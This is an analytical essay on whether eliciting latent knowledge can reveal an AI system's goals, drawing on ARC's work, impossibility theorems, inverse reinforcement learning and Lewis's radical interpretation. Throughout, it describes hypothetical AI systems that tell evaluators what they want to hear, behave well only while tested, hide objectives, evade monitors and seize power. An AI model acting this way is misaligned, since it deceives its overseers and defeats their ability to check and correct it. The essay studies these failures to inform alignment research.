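Suppose the engineer judges every piece of training code correctly. Agreeing with the engineer and telling the truth then require the same answers throughout training, so by the lemma, training may produce either an evaluation simulator or an honest system. If somebody later submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, an honest system that spots the flaw will call the code incorrect, while an evaluation simulator will call it correct. Perfect feedback in training therefore can't rule out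 the evaluation simulator if the engineer would make a mistake in some situation outside training.

The result can be worse if the engineer makes mistakes during training. Friedl and colleagues call mistakes *learnable* if the system can tell from what it observes that the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. They prove that if the mistakes are learnable, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

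Suppose, for example, that 40% of the code with tidy comments is correct, but that the engineer finds tidy comments reassuring and approves 90% of it. An honest system that can see only the comments would answer "incorrect" and agree with the engineer 10% of the time, whereas a system that answered "correct" would agree with him 90% of the time. The honest system gets a much lower reward, so it isn't robustly capable by the measure that training uses. This proof doesn't need ambiguity, because the wrong goal gets a higher reward.

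Random mistakes are less harmful. If the engineer misjudged one piece of code in ten at random, he would approve 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of the tidy code, so the honest answer, "incorrect", would still be the one most likely to please him.

Developers' wrong labels about goals can follow a pattern that a reporter could learn. Suppose developers label a vault's goal "the diamond" when the vault behaves well only because it suspects a test. A reporter that could recognise this suspicion could learn to repeat the mistake, and training would reward it for doing so.

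### What the theorems assume

The theorem about perfect feedback assumes that the training strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, meaning that for all the developers know, it may produce any of them. Most of the result follows from this assumption, because if nothing in training favours an honest system over one that gets the same rewards without being honest, training may produce the second. Christiano and colleagues had already made this point informally in 2021. The proof makes it more general, since it doesn't depend on how people reason or what the network looks like inside. But it gives no probabilities, so a strategy that produced an honest system 999 times in 1,000 could still count as one that "may" produce an evaluation simulator.

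Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of those variables. This removes the problem of translating between a network's concepts and human ones, which ARC regarded as the core of ELK. The theorems therefore show that a difficulty would remain even if the translation problem were solved. The assumption is harder to accept for questions about goals, because the AI controlling a vault may be pursuing something for which people have no word.

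The theorem about learnable mistakes also requires that the system's answer affect its reward directly, not by changing anything else in the world. A system that judges code for a fixed mark meets this condition. A vault might not, if its owner cancels plans because of its answers and the vault's reward depends on what happens afterwards.

### The circle

Friedl and colleagues compare ELK with mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people reveal private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by stating what the object is worth to them. The auctioneer takes what bidders want as given and sets rules that make honesty serve their interests, which works only because the winner receives the object. In ELK, the system has to stay honest when nobody will reward it for its answer. Friedl and colleagues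 therefore argue that training has to shape the system's utility function so that it generalises to honest behaviour.

If trusting an honest answer already requires knowing a goal, then a solution to ELK includes a solution to one problem about goals, and using the system's answers to establish its goals risks circularity. When the owner asks the vault whether it protects the diamond, the answer is evidence only if the vault is honest. On a question nobody can check, its honesty depends on whether it aims to report its beliefs or to satisfy its evaluator, which is itself a question about its goals that nobody can check. *elk shaving*, a LessWrong post, raises the same objection by asking how trusting the answer differs from trusting the AI not to deceive anyone.

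The owner can't escape this circularity by asking the vault another question. Suppose he asks, "Do you tell us what you believe, or what we would accept?" An honest system answers that it reports its beliefs. An evaluation simulator gives the answer its evaluators would judge correct, so if they think it is honest, it answers the same way. The answer therefore shouldn't change the owner's mind about which system he has.

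The circle may make full reduction less useful, but it doesn't refute it. Full reduction is only the claim that if someone has a solution to ELK, they can also learn the system's goals. A solution to ELK gives honest answers by definition, so anyone who has one has already overcome the difficulty. But people usually reduce one problem to another because they hope to solve the other one separately. If developers can't get honest answers without controlling what the answerer aims at, they can't set goals aside while they work on ELK and expect to learn them from the answers at the end.

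The circle would also be less serious if knowing only that a system answers honestly were enough for developers to learn much else about what it was pursuing. Some evidence suggests that honesty can be separate from a system's other aims. After Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes, it confessed to its hidden objectives but completed them about as often as before, and was about as good at evading the monitor. Someone could therefore have learned about a bad objective from a system that was still pursuing it.

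But Li and colleagues could check the confessions against the objectives in the model's instructions, so they had evidence that didn't depend on already trusting the model. The model's honesty also depended on how they asked. Interviews worked best when they began with a multiple-choice question, which seemed to commit the model to its first honest answer. When they dropped that question and asked more openly about the secret objective, the model more often denied having one or refused to answer. Its honesty looks more like a habit that some conversations bring out than a settled aim of reporting its beliefs.

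OpenAI has tried to reward honesty separately from performance on the main task. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method in which a model produces a second output, a confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. This should weaken one of the model's motives for lying, protecting its score on the main task. But something still has to judge whether the confession is honest, so a model could learn to satisfy that judge without being honest.

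### Reporters that have no aims

The circularity argument depends on the answerer having aims, but ARC's reporter need not have any. It may be a fixed function that takes the predictor's internal state and a question and returns an answer, with no desire for approval. To trust it, the developers need to know whether it computes what the predictor represents as true or what a person would conclude. This is a question about its mechanism, which they could in principle answer without attributing a goal to anything.

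The theorems use "goal" in a weak sense. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from situations to ways of acting, and say that it pursues a goal if those ways of acting are the best for that goal. This is a behavioural goal, because the agent doesn't have to represent it internally. The overseer's question about the vault usually concerns a learned final goal. Knowing that a reporter behaves as if it aimed at the truth is therefore different from already knowing the vault's final goal, so trusting the reporter's answer about that goal is not strictly circular.

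This reply removes the circularity, but the system's answers can still be wrong. Friedl and colleagues note that their results also apply to systems that are not agents, such as "Scientist AI", a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others. A fixed function that computes the engineer's verdict will approve the flawed code just as reliably as a system that is trying to please him. The developers still have to find out which function they have trained, and they can't do that from its answers in training.

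The reply is also weaker for some answerers than for others:

| Source of the answer | What developers need to know to trust it | Is this a question about goals? |
|---|---|---|
| A simple reporter attached to the vault | Which function it computes | No |
| A reporter that plans its own answers | What its plans are meant to achieve | Yes, about the reporter |
| The network that runs the vault | Whether its aims give it a reason to lie | Yes, about the vault itself |

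In the last row, trusting the answer does require already knowing a goal. The same weights produce the vault's plans and its account of them, so a network that intends to take the diamond has a reason to deny it. Someone who questions a chatbot about its aims is usually in this position, which is a reason to prefer a separate reporter where developers can build one.

### Evidence from inside the network

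The theorems cover training strategies that depend only on what the agent does. Two systems that give the same answers may compute them differently, and a strategy that takes account of the computation need not be indifferent between them. The theorem about perfect feedback then doesn't apply. ARC's penalties on computing time and on the use of late stages of the predictor are strategies of this kind, because they depend on how a reporter arrives at its answers. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

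"Impossibility" is thus a strong word for what they have shown. Developers can't get a guarantee from behaviour alone, so they need something else that favours the honest system. A particular penalty or probe may or may not favour it, and a badly chosen penalty may favour the evaluation simulator instead.

Looking inside a network may not always help, either. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a limit from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond which outputs it gives for which inputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, examining them would reveal no more than watching its behaviour. ARC plans to avoid this problem by watching the network during training and recording each new structure as it forms.

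Nothing suggests that ordinary training scrambles a network this badly, so the argument isn't a reason to expect interpretability to fail on the networks people build. It only limits what anyone can guarantee for every possible network.

### ARC on deceptive alignment and learned optimisers

ARC's own statements about goals and ELK are consistent with this. Christiano and colleagues outline a plan for using a solution to ELK to build better rewards for powerful systems, then warn that even with a perfect implementation, the final system might behave well in training and seek power once deployed. If solving ELK automatically revealed every goal, they could have removed this danger by asking the system about its goals. They say instead that the techniques needed for ELK "would likely be directly applicable to deceptive alignment".

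The lemma on goal misgeneralisation gives some support to the shared-method claim. It applies both to a system that may aim at the truth or at its evaluator's approval and to a vault that may protect the diamond or a picture of it. But although the two cases share an obstacle, the same method may not overcome it in both.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the Alignment Research Center's most concrete proposal for a method that could serve both purposes. In 2022 the center described an imaginary network that forecasts video but wants as many paperclips as possible. It forecasts accurately during training because it has worked out that it must do so to survive, but later gives false forecasts to help a robot rebellion. In training, its decision to be honest stays the same and its forecasts vary with its beliefs about the world, whereas during the rebellion they vary with its strategy. A detector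 that recognised this new cause could raise an alarm, and the developers could shut the network down and retrain it, unless a shutdown would itself be disastrous.

Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2021 report, told Filan (2023) he hopes that an AI deceiving its developers and an AI tampering with its sensors are "not as different as they've historically been conceptualized", because in both cases the system has stopped choosing its actions the way it did during training. Suppose a system checks the date every morning and plans to turn against people on day 50, but training ends on day 40. Part of the explanation for its good behaviour in training is that the check always shows that day 50 has not arrived. On day 50 the result changes, the explanation no longer holds, and the detector raises an alarm.

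The alarm would go off even if nobody could tell what the system was about to do. That makes the method attractive for safety, but it falls far short of eliciting a goal, because the developers would learn that the system had begun to work differently without learning that it wanted paperclips. Xu also acknowledges that such a detector might raise too many alarms, for instance when a system first sees a date in 2024. Winer thinks that anomaly detection would cure deceptive alignment if it worked, but writes that he can't begin to explain how it would work.

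*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* treats ELK and alignment robustness as separate problems. Alignment robustness means that a system keeps trying to do what its operators want when it meets unfamiliar inputs, and deceptive alignment is the main example of its failure. ARC hopes to approach both problems with mathematical explanations of how a network produces its behaviour. An explanation of how a rare catastrophe could come about would help with robustness, and an explanation of why a model gives a particular report would help with ELK. ARC adds that ELK could contribute to robustness, since developers could check whether a model's beliefs are consistent with its actions being helpful. This is at most a partial reduction of eliciting goals to ELK, because the developers would have to infer the goal themselves by comparing the model's beliefs with its actions.

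Christiano and colleagues were much less confident about systems that optimise internally, writing that they had "very little idea how hard ELK will turn out to be" for them. In one of their examples, a predictor trains a small model of its own while it works. A vault's predictor might do this to simulate how the doors move. The small model has latent knowledge too, so the reporter faces a second ELK problem inside the first. An honest reporter would have to handle this problem as carefully as the developers handled the original. A reporter that only minimises its training loss could instead build an inner reporter that answers as a person would. Christiano and colleagues call this a meta-human-simulator, and ask why a learned model would do the extra work if its only goal was a low loss.

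One of their ideas is to ask for a certificate with each answer, meaning evidence that an honest procedure produced it. Another is to do nothing special and hope that a method that works on the outer system also works on whatever is inside it. They doubt this would work for a system that chooses plans by how low a loss it expects from them. If the system is powerful enough, it can probably tell whether a question could have come up in training, and it may answer quite differently if the question could not have.

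Networks that optimise internally are also the most likely to have learned final goals, so a method that worked on the simple SmartVault would not show how to handle the most important cases. A method that worked on those networks too could still meet ARC's standard without making a network report what it was optimising for.

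## What elicited beliefs could show about goals indirectly

Even if no method could make a network report what it is optimising for, honest answers about the world could still help its overseers. Overseers could reject harmful plans whatever their purpose, ask what the system would do unsupervised, or infer its goal from its beliefs and actions. All three uses require a reporter that already answers honestly, and Friedl and colleagues proved that correct feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee one.

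### Rejecting plans by their results

An honest reporter would let the owner of the original SmartVault reject any plan that would lose the diamond. This check works even if a saboteur has reversed the search, because the reporter's answer depends on what the plan would do, not on why the search selected it.

The check covers only the results the owner asks about. A plan could keep the diamond on its pedestal until tomorrow and give a robber the key the day after. A search for ways to lose the diamond is especially likely to find plans like this, so the owner needs a way to know which questions are enough.

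Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow questions are enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can decide later what a good future would be. Narrow questions suit the task of keeping people safe because, in a world that is going well, it is obvious whether people are alive and healthy. The AI doesn't need to be right about borderline cases, because something has already gone wrong if that is debatable.

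The reporter does need to distinguish between different explanations for a picture of people who look safe. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met their needs, they went on living normally, and working cameras recorded them. But the camera might be pointing at a film, the people might be actors trained to look happy, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. In each of these cases, the picture looks normal only because someone has worked to make it look that way. The reporter doesn't have to describe that work. ARC would even accept "it happened by chance", as long as the reporter didn't give the ordinary explanation.

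### Scoring futures by delegation

An AI that chooses among many acceptable plans also needs a way to score them. Asking it how good a plan's consequences are goes far beyond narrow elicitation, and people today may lack the concepts to judge the distant future. Christiano and colleagues sketch an alternative they call indirect normativity, in which people judge only whom they would trust to decide.

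Suppose the AI is considering whether to lock a door. Each choice leads to a slightly different version of the owner tomorrow. With honest answers about the next 24 hours, the owner can decide which version they would rather leave later decisions to. If one of them missed a meal, the owner will probably prefer the other. The full procedure repeats this choice:

1. From all the people in all the futures that the AI is considering, the owner picks a favourite delegate, H₁. This is usually a version of the owner from the near future, but it can be someone wiser.
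2. The AI predicts whom H₁ would pick from the same futures. That person is H₂, who picks H₃, and so on.
3. After many steps, the AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

Each delegate judges only what happens to people over a short period, but later delegates may have learned enough to judge the distant future. The owner can therefore give weight to considerations they don't yet understand.

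The AI can keep people safe and gather resources for them to use once they have decided what they want, so it doesn't have to predict their eventual wants in detail. The scheme depends on the assumptions that these two tasks are compatible and that people are content for AI systems to wait for their decisions. A small mistake at each step could still make the whole chain go wrong. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already run it, as their choices today affect what kind of person will be choosing tomorrow.

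In delegation, people define a goal, and developers then train a system to pursue it. This procedure doesn't reveal what the AI itself was trying to do, so it is an alternative to eliciting the system's learned final goal. It doesn't support any version of the claim that eliciting goals reduces to eliciting latent knowledge. Rejecting plans supports a partial reduction, but only for the results of a current plan.

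### Manipulation and the system that training produces

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge subtle manipulation as one gap. In their example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has designed to make people value paperclips. Five years later, they decide to devote their time to making paperclips. Nothing bad seems to have happened along the way, so each version of the person would have been happy to delegate to the next. A narrow reporter would not reveal the trick, because it can treat anything that people don't understand as chance. It therefore can't distinguish random noise from a plan that works for reasons nobody understands.

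The proposed remedy relies on manipulation being rare. Suppose a person could have watched any of 1,000 advertisements and had no preference among them. If 999 of the resulting versions of that person would think a world full of paperclips was bad, the AI can discount the one who disagrees, and nobody has to recognise the manipulation.

However, the same averaging could also discount sound judgement. If most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, those who breathed ordinary air and stayed sane would be the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore add a preference for conditions like those people are adapted to. They also want people in one possible future to judge a different one, so that an AI couldn't raise a future's score by manipulating the people in it. They call this proposal their current best guess and say that making it precise involves many complications.

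The other gap would remain even if the scores were perfect. Christiano and colleagues imagine Cakey, an AI that developers reward for baking delicious cakes. It eventually seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes top marks. The developers could train a replacement on scores from the delegation scheme, but the replacement might score well only because it was waiting to be released. Checking its plans would catch this only if it submitted each plan to an honest reporter before acting. A single network that controls the vault's doors might open them without submitting a plan first.

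### Asking what the system would do alone

The owner could look for such a system by turning the question about its goal into a question about the world: "If this system ran the vault alone for a month, would the diamond still be there?" The question doesn't mention aims, but the answer depends on them, because the system's goal affects what it does during the month. Suppose that a robber will come with a photograph to put over the lens:

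| What the vault is like | Would the diamond still be there? | Would the camera show a diamond? |
|---|---|---|
| It protects the diamond and stops the robber | Yes | Yes |
| It protects the diamond, but the robber outwits it | No | Yes |
| It protects the picture and lets the robber go | No | Yes |
| It tries to get rid of both | No | No |

A "no" to the question about the diamond would be enough reason to keep supervising the system, even though it could reflect incompetence rather than a bad goal. A "yes" is weaker evidence because a vault that protected the picture would also keep the diamond in a month without robbers. The owner would therefore have to ask about many kinds of month.

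Asking about the diamond has an advantage over asking about the goal directly. The question has a clear answer even if the vault is protecting something people have no word for, or has only a behavioural goal that nothing inside it represents.

Answering the question requires a lot of self-prediction. The original predictor takes actions as an input, so it would also have to simulate the search to work out which plan it would choose, forecast the result, and repeat this for a month. A single network may already forecast its own actions in familiar situations, but it may be unable to foresee what it would do alone, in which case its honest "yes" could be wrong. Even if the network had only a 1% chance each day of mispredicting an important action, it would get through 30 days without such an error only about 74% of the time.

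Christiano and colleagues doubt whether conditional questions fall within ELK. Their delegation scheme needs such questions because the AI has to predict what a person would say next week if it took one action now and another later. They write that it is "unclear if this is a reasonable ask", and consider it plausible only because an agent that makes long-term plans must consider such possibilities at least implicitly. They expect more difficulty when the AI has to reason about adversaries or future copies of itself that are weighing several options. They think this could well remain an open problem even with a solution to narrow ELK.

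The question about the vault is harder than theirs in one respect. Theirs specifies the AI's actions, but this one requires the AI to work out what it would do during a month alone. The question also fits ARC's informal criteria for knowledge poorly, because those criteria cover real things that have observable effects and matter to the training loss. If the owner never leaves the system alone, the month never happens and has no effects. Developers could stage shorter unsupervised periods and train the system on the results, but a system that suspected a test might behave well during them.

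Conditional questions therefore allow a partial reduction if we also assume that ELK covers them and that the system can predict its own behaviour in the situation described. They work best for behavioural goals and for current plans that would continue through the month. They can reveal a learned final goal only through its effects in situations that someone thinks to ask about.

### A door that opens at night

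Elicited beliefs can also help to explain what a system has already done. Suppose the vault opens its outer door at two in the morning to people whom the owner can't see. Until now, the owner thought there was a 90% chance that the vault was protecting the diamond and a 10% chance that it was trying to lose it. With some made-up chances of opening the door, the owner should update like this:

| Whom the vault believes is outside | Chance of opening if it protects the diamond | Chance of opening if it is trying to lose the diamond | Probability, once it has opened, that it is trying to lose the diamond |
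|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves | 1% | 90% | 91% |
| Repairers | 90% | 30% | 4% |
| The owner has no idea, and thinks each equally likely | 45.5% | 60% | 13% |

The figure for thieves is (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.91. The open door is strong evidence one way or the other if the owner knows what the vault believed, but it hardly changes their mind otherwise. "Who is outside?" is an ordinary narrow question, and the relevant answer is the one the vault believed, even if it is false. If thieves had deceived the vault by dressing as repairers, opening the door would have been a mistake, not a betrayal.

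The need for this information is a general feature of choices. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, explain that in Jeffrey's decision theory, an agent's preferences determine only the products of probabilities and utilities, not each separately. Let *p* be the probability that the vault assigns to repairers being outside, *a* the value it places on letting repairers in, and *b* the loss it expects from letting thieves in. It opens the door if

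*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

The vault might open the door because it is almost sure that repairers are outside, or because it gives little weight to keeping thieves out. If a reporter reveals that *p* was 0.2, then *b* must be less than a quarter of *a*, so the vault gives much less weight to keeping thieves out than its owner would like. By comparing many nights with different values of *p*, the owner could estimate the ratio of *b* to *a* quite closely.

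Several goals could still explain why the vault opened the door. If it believed thieves were outside, it might have opened the door to protect the diamond by trapping them in the corridor. The owner could test this by asking whether the vault expected the inner doors to hold. But if it believed repairers had come to mend a camera, it had a good reason to let them in whether it was protecting the diamond or the camera's picture of it. As long as it expected to keep both, its beliefs about that night would not reveal which it was protecting.

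### Radical interpretation

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) considers the same task in its most general form. He imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. Chalmers contrasts this with Donald Davidson's earlier version, in which the interpreter knows only how a person behaves.

Lewis's interpreter relies on principles drawn from common sense. The interpreter follows the Rationalization Principle by attributing beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. The interpreter follows the Principle of Charity by attributing the beliefs and desires the interpreter thinks Karl ought to have, while allowing for differences in Karl's evidence and upbringing.

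One method Lewis discusses, which borrows from Davidson, settles Karl's beliefs before using his behaviour to revise his desires. The owner reasoned this way about the open door, with ELK supplying the beliefs. Lewis doubted that the method was adequate, partly because it doesn't also use Karl's behaviour to constrain his beliefs. The same objection applies to the vault. If the reporter states that the vault believes thieves are outside, but the vault has just switched on the work lights and unlocked the tool cupboard, the owner should suspect the reporter as well as the vault.

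The Principle of Charity is a poor guide to an AI system's goals because it would lead the owner to assume that the vault wants roughly what they want, which is what they are trying to find out. Lewis considered the common-sense theory behind his principles very well confirmed for human beings, but that is little reason to trust it for neural networks. The Rationalization Principle can also mislead. Under it, the language model that picked up useless keys in a maze would seem to value keys, although it may only have learned an association from training.

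Lewis refused to accept that two different interpretations of someone's beliefs and desires could both fit all the principles perfectly. If someone proved they could, he would conclude that some principles were missing. The owner may still be unable to find the vault's goal, because Lewis's interpreter knows far more than the owner does, including how Karl would act in situations that never arise. That interpreter would know what the vault would do if a photograph covered the lens, even if the owner had no record of that happening.

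In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) adds that the best interpretation of Karl is the one that works best for his kind in general. He compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator, whose internal states still mean what they mean in other calculators of the same model. An overseer could similarly study many copies of one network in many situations. But Lewis admits that it may be unclear which kind someone belongs to, and that a person's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that the best interpretations conflict.

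### From past behaviour to new situations

Inverse reinforcement learning is a more practical version of this task, in which machine learning researchers infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) describe in *General agents contain world models*, a planner uses a world model and a goal to work out how to behave, while inverse reinforcement learning uses a world model and behaviour to identify the goal. A solution to ELK could supply part of the world model.

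That would not usually be enough to identify the goal. As *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains, infinitely many reward functions fit an agent's behaviour in any single task. Some differences between them don't matter, since adding the same amount to the reward in every state changes no decision, but the difference between rewarding a diamond and rewarding its picture does. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the reward function can be identified uniquely by observing two agents that share it but have different discount rates, which set how much they value future rewards. Overseers may not need a unique answer, either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the remaining candidates may all lead to the same outcome in a given application. The owner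 could safely ignore the difference between the diamond and its picture if the two always occurred together, but a camera can fail, and a robber can show it a photograph.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how far past behaviour can predict what a system will do in a new situation. For most of the paper they assume that observers know the system's goal but not its beliefs, the reverse of the owner's problem. In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its usual patients. It then has to treat people who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two sets of beliefs fit everything that observers have seen:

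| Possible beliefs of the AI | Chance that treatment A works on the new patients | Chance that treatment B works on the new patients | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 20% | 80% | B |
| The other set | 80% | 40% | A |

Observers therefore can't predict which treatment the AI will choose, even though they know it is trying to cure people. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which observers can rule out a choice after such a change. They also prove that if the AI knows which variables have changed but not how, observers can't rule out any choice. Eliciting the AI's beliefs would help here, because an honest answer to "How likely is treatment B to work on these patients?" would remove much of the uncertainty.

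Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI whose own goal differs from the one that observers can measure. If observers assume nothing about how the two goals are related, they can't infer anything about what the AI will choose in a new situation. Bellot and colleagues then suppose that whenever a medical test indicates that a patient is healthy, the patient is also healthy by the AI's own standard at least 90% of the time. The advantage the AI sees in one treatment, A or B, over the other can range from −1 to 1, and observers can rule out a treatment only if the other's advantage must be above zero. Under this assumption, B's advantage over A could still be as low as −0.64, and A's over B as low as −0.82, so observers can't rule out either. Even if they knew what the AI believed about its patients, they would not learn from this how closely its goal matched the intended one.

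Combining beliefs with behaviour thus partly reduces eliciting goals to eliciting latent knowledge, assuming the system acts rationally on its beliefs. It is most useful for a current plan, because the actions and the beliefs behind them are available together, and for a behavioural goal, which only has to describe the behaviour well. It can also show whether a system is following an instructed goal. It can rule out candidates for a learned final goal only in situations where they would lead to different actions, and even then a system that suspects a test may hide the difference.
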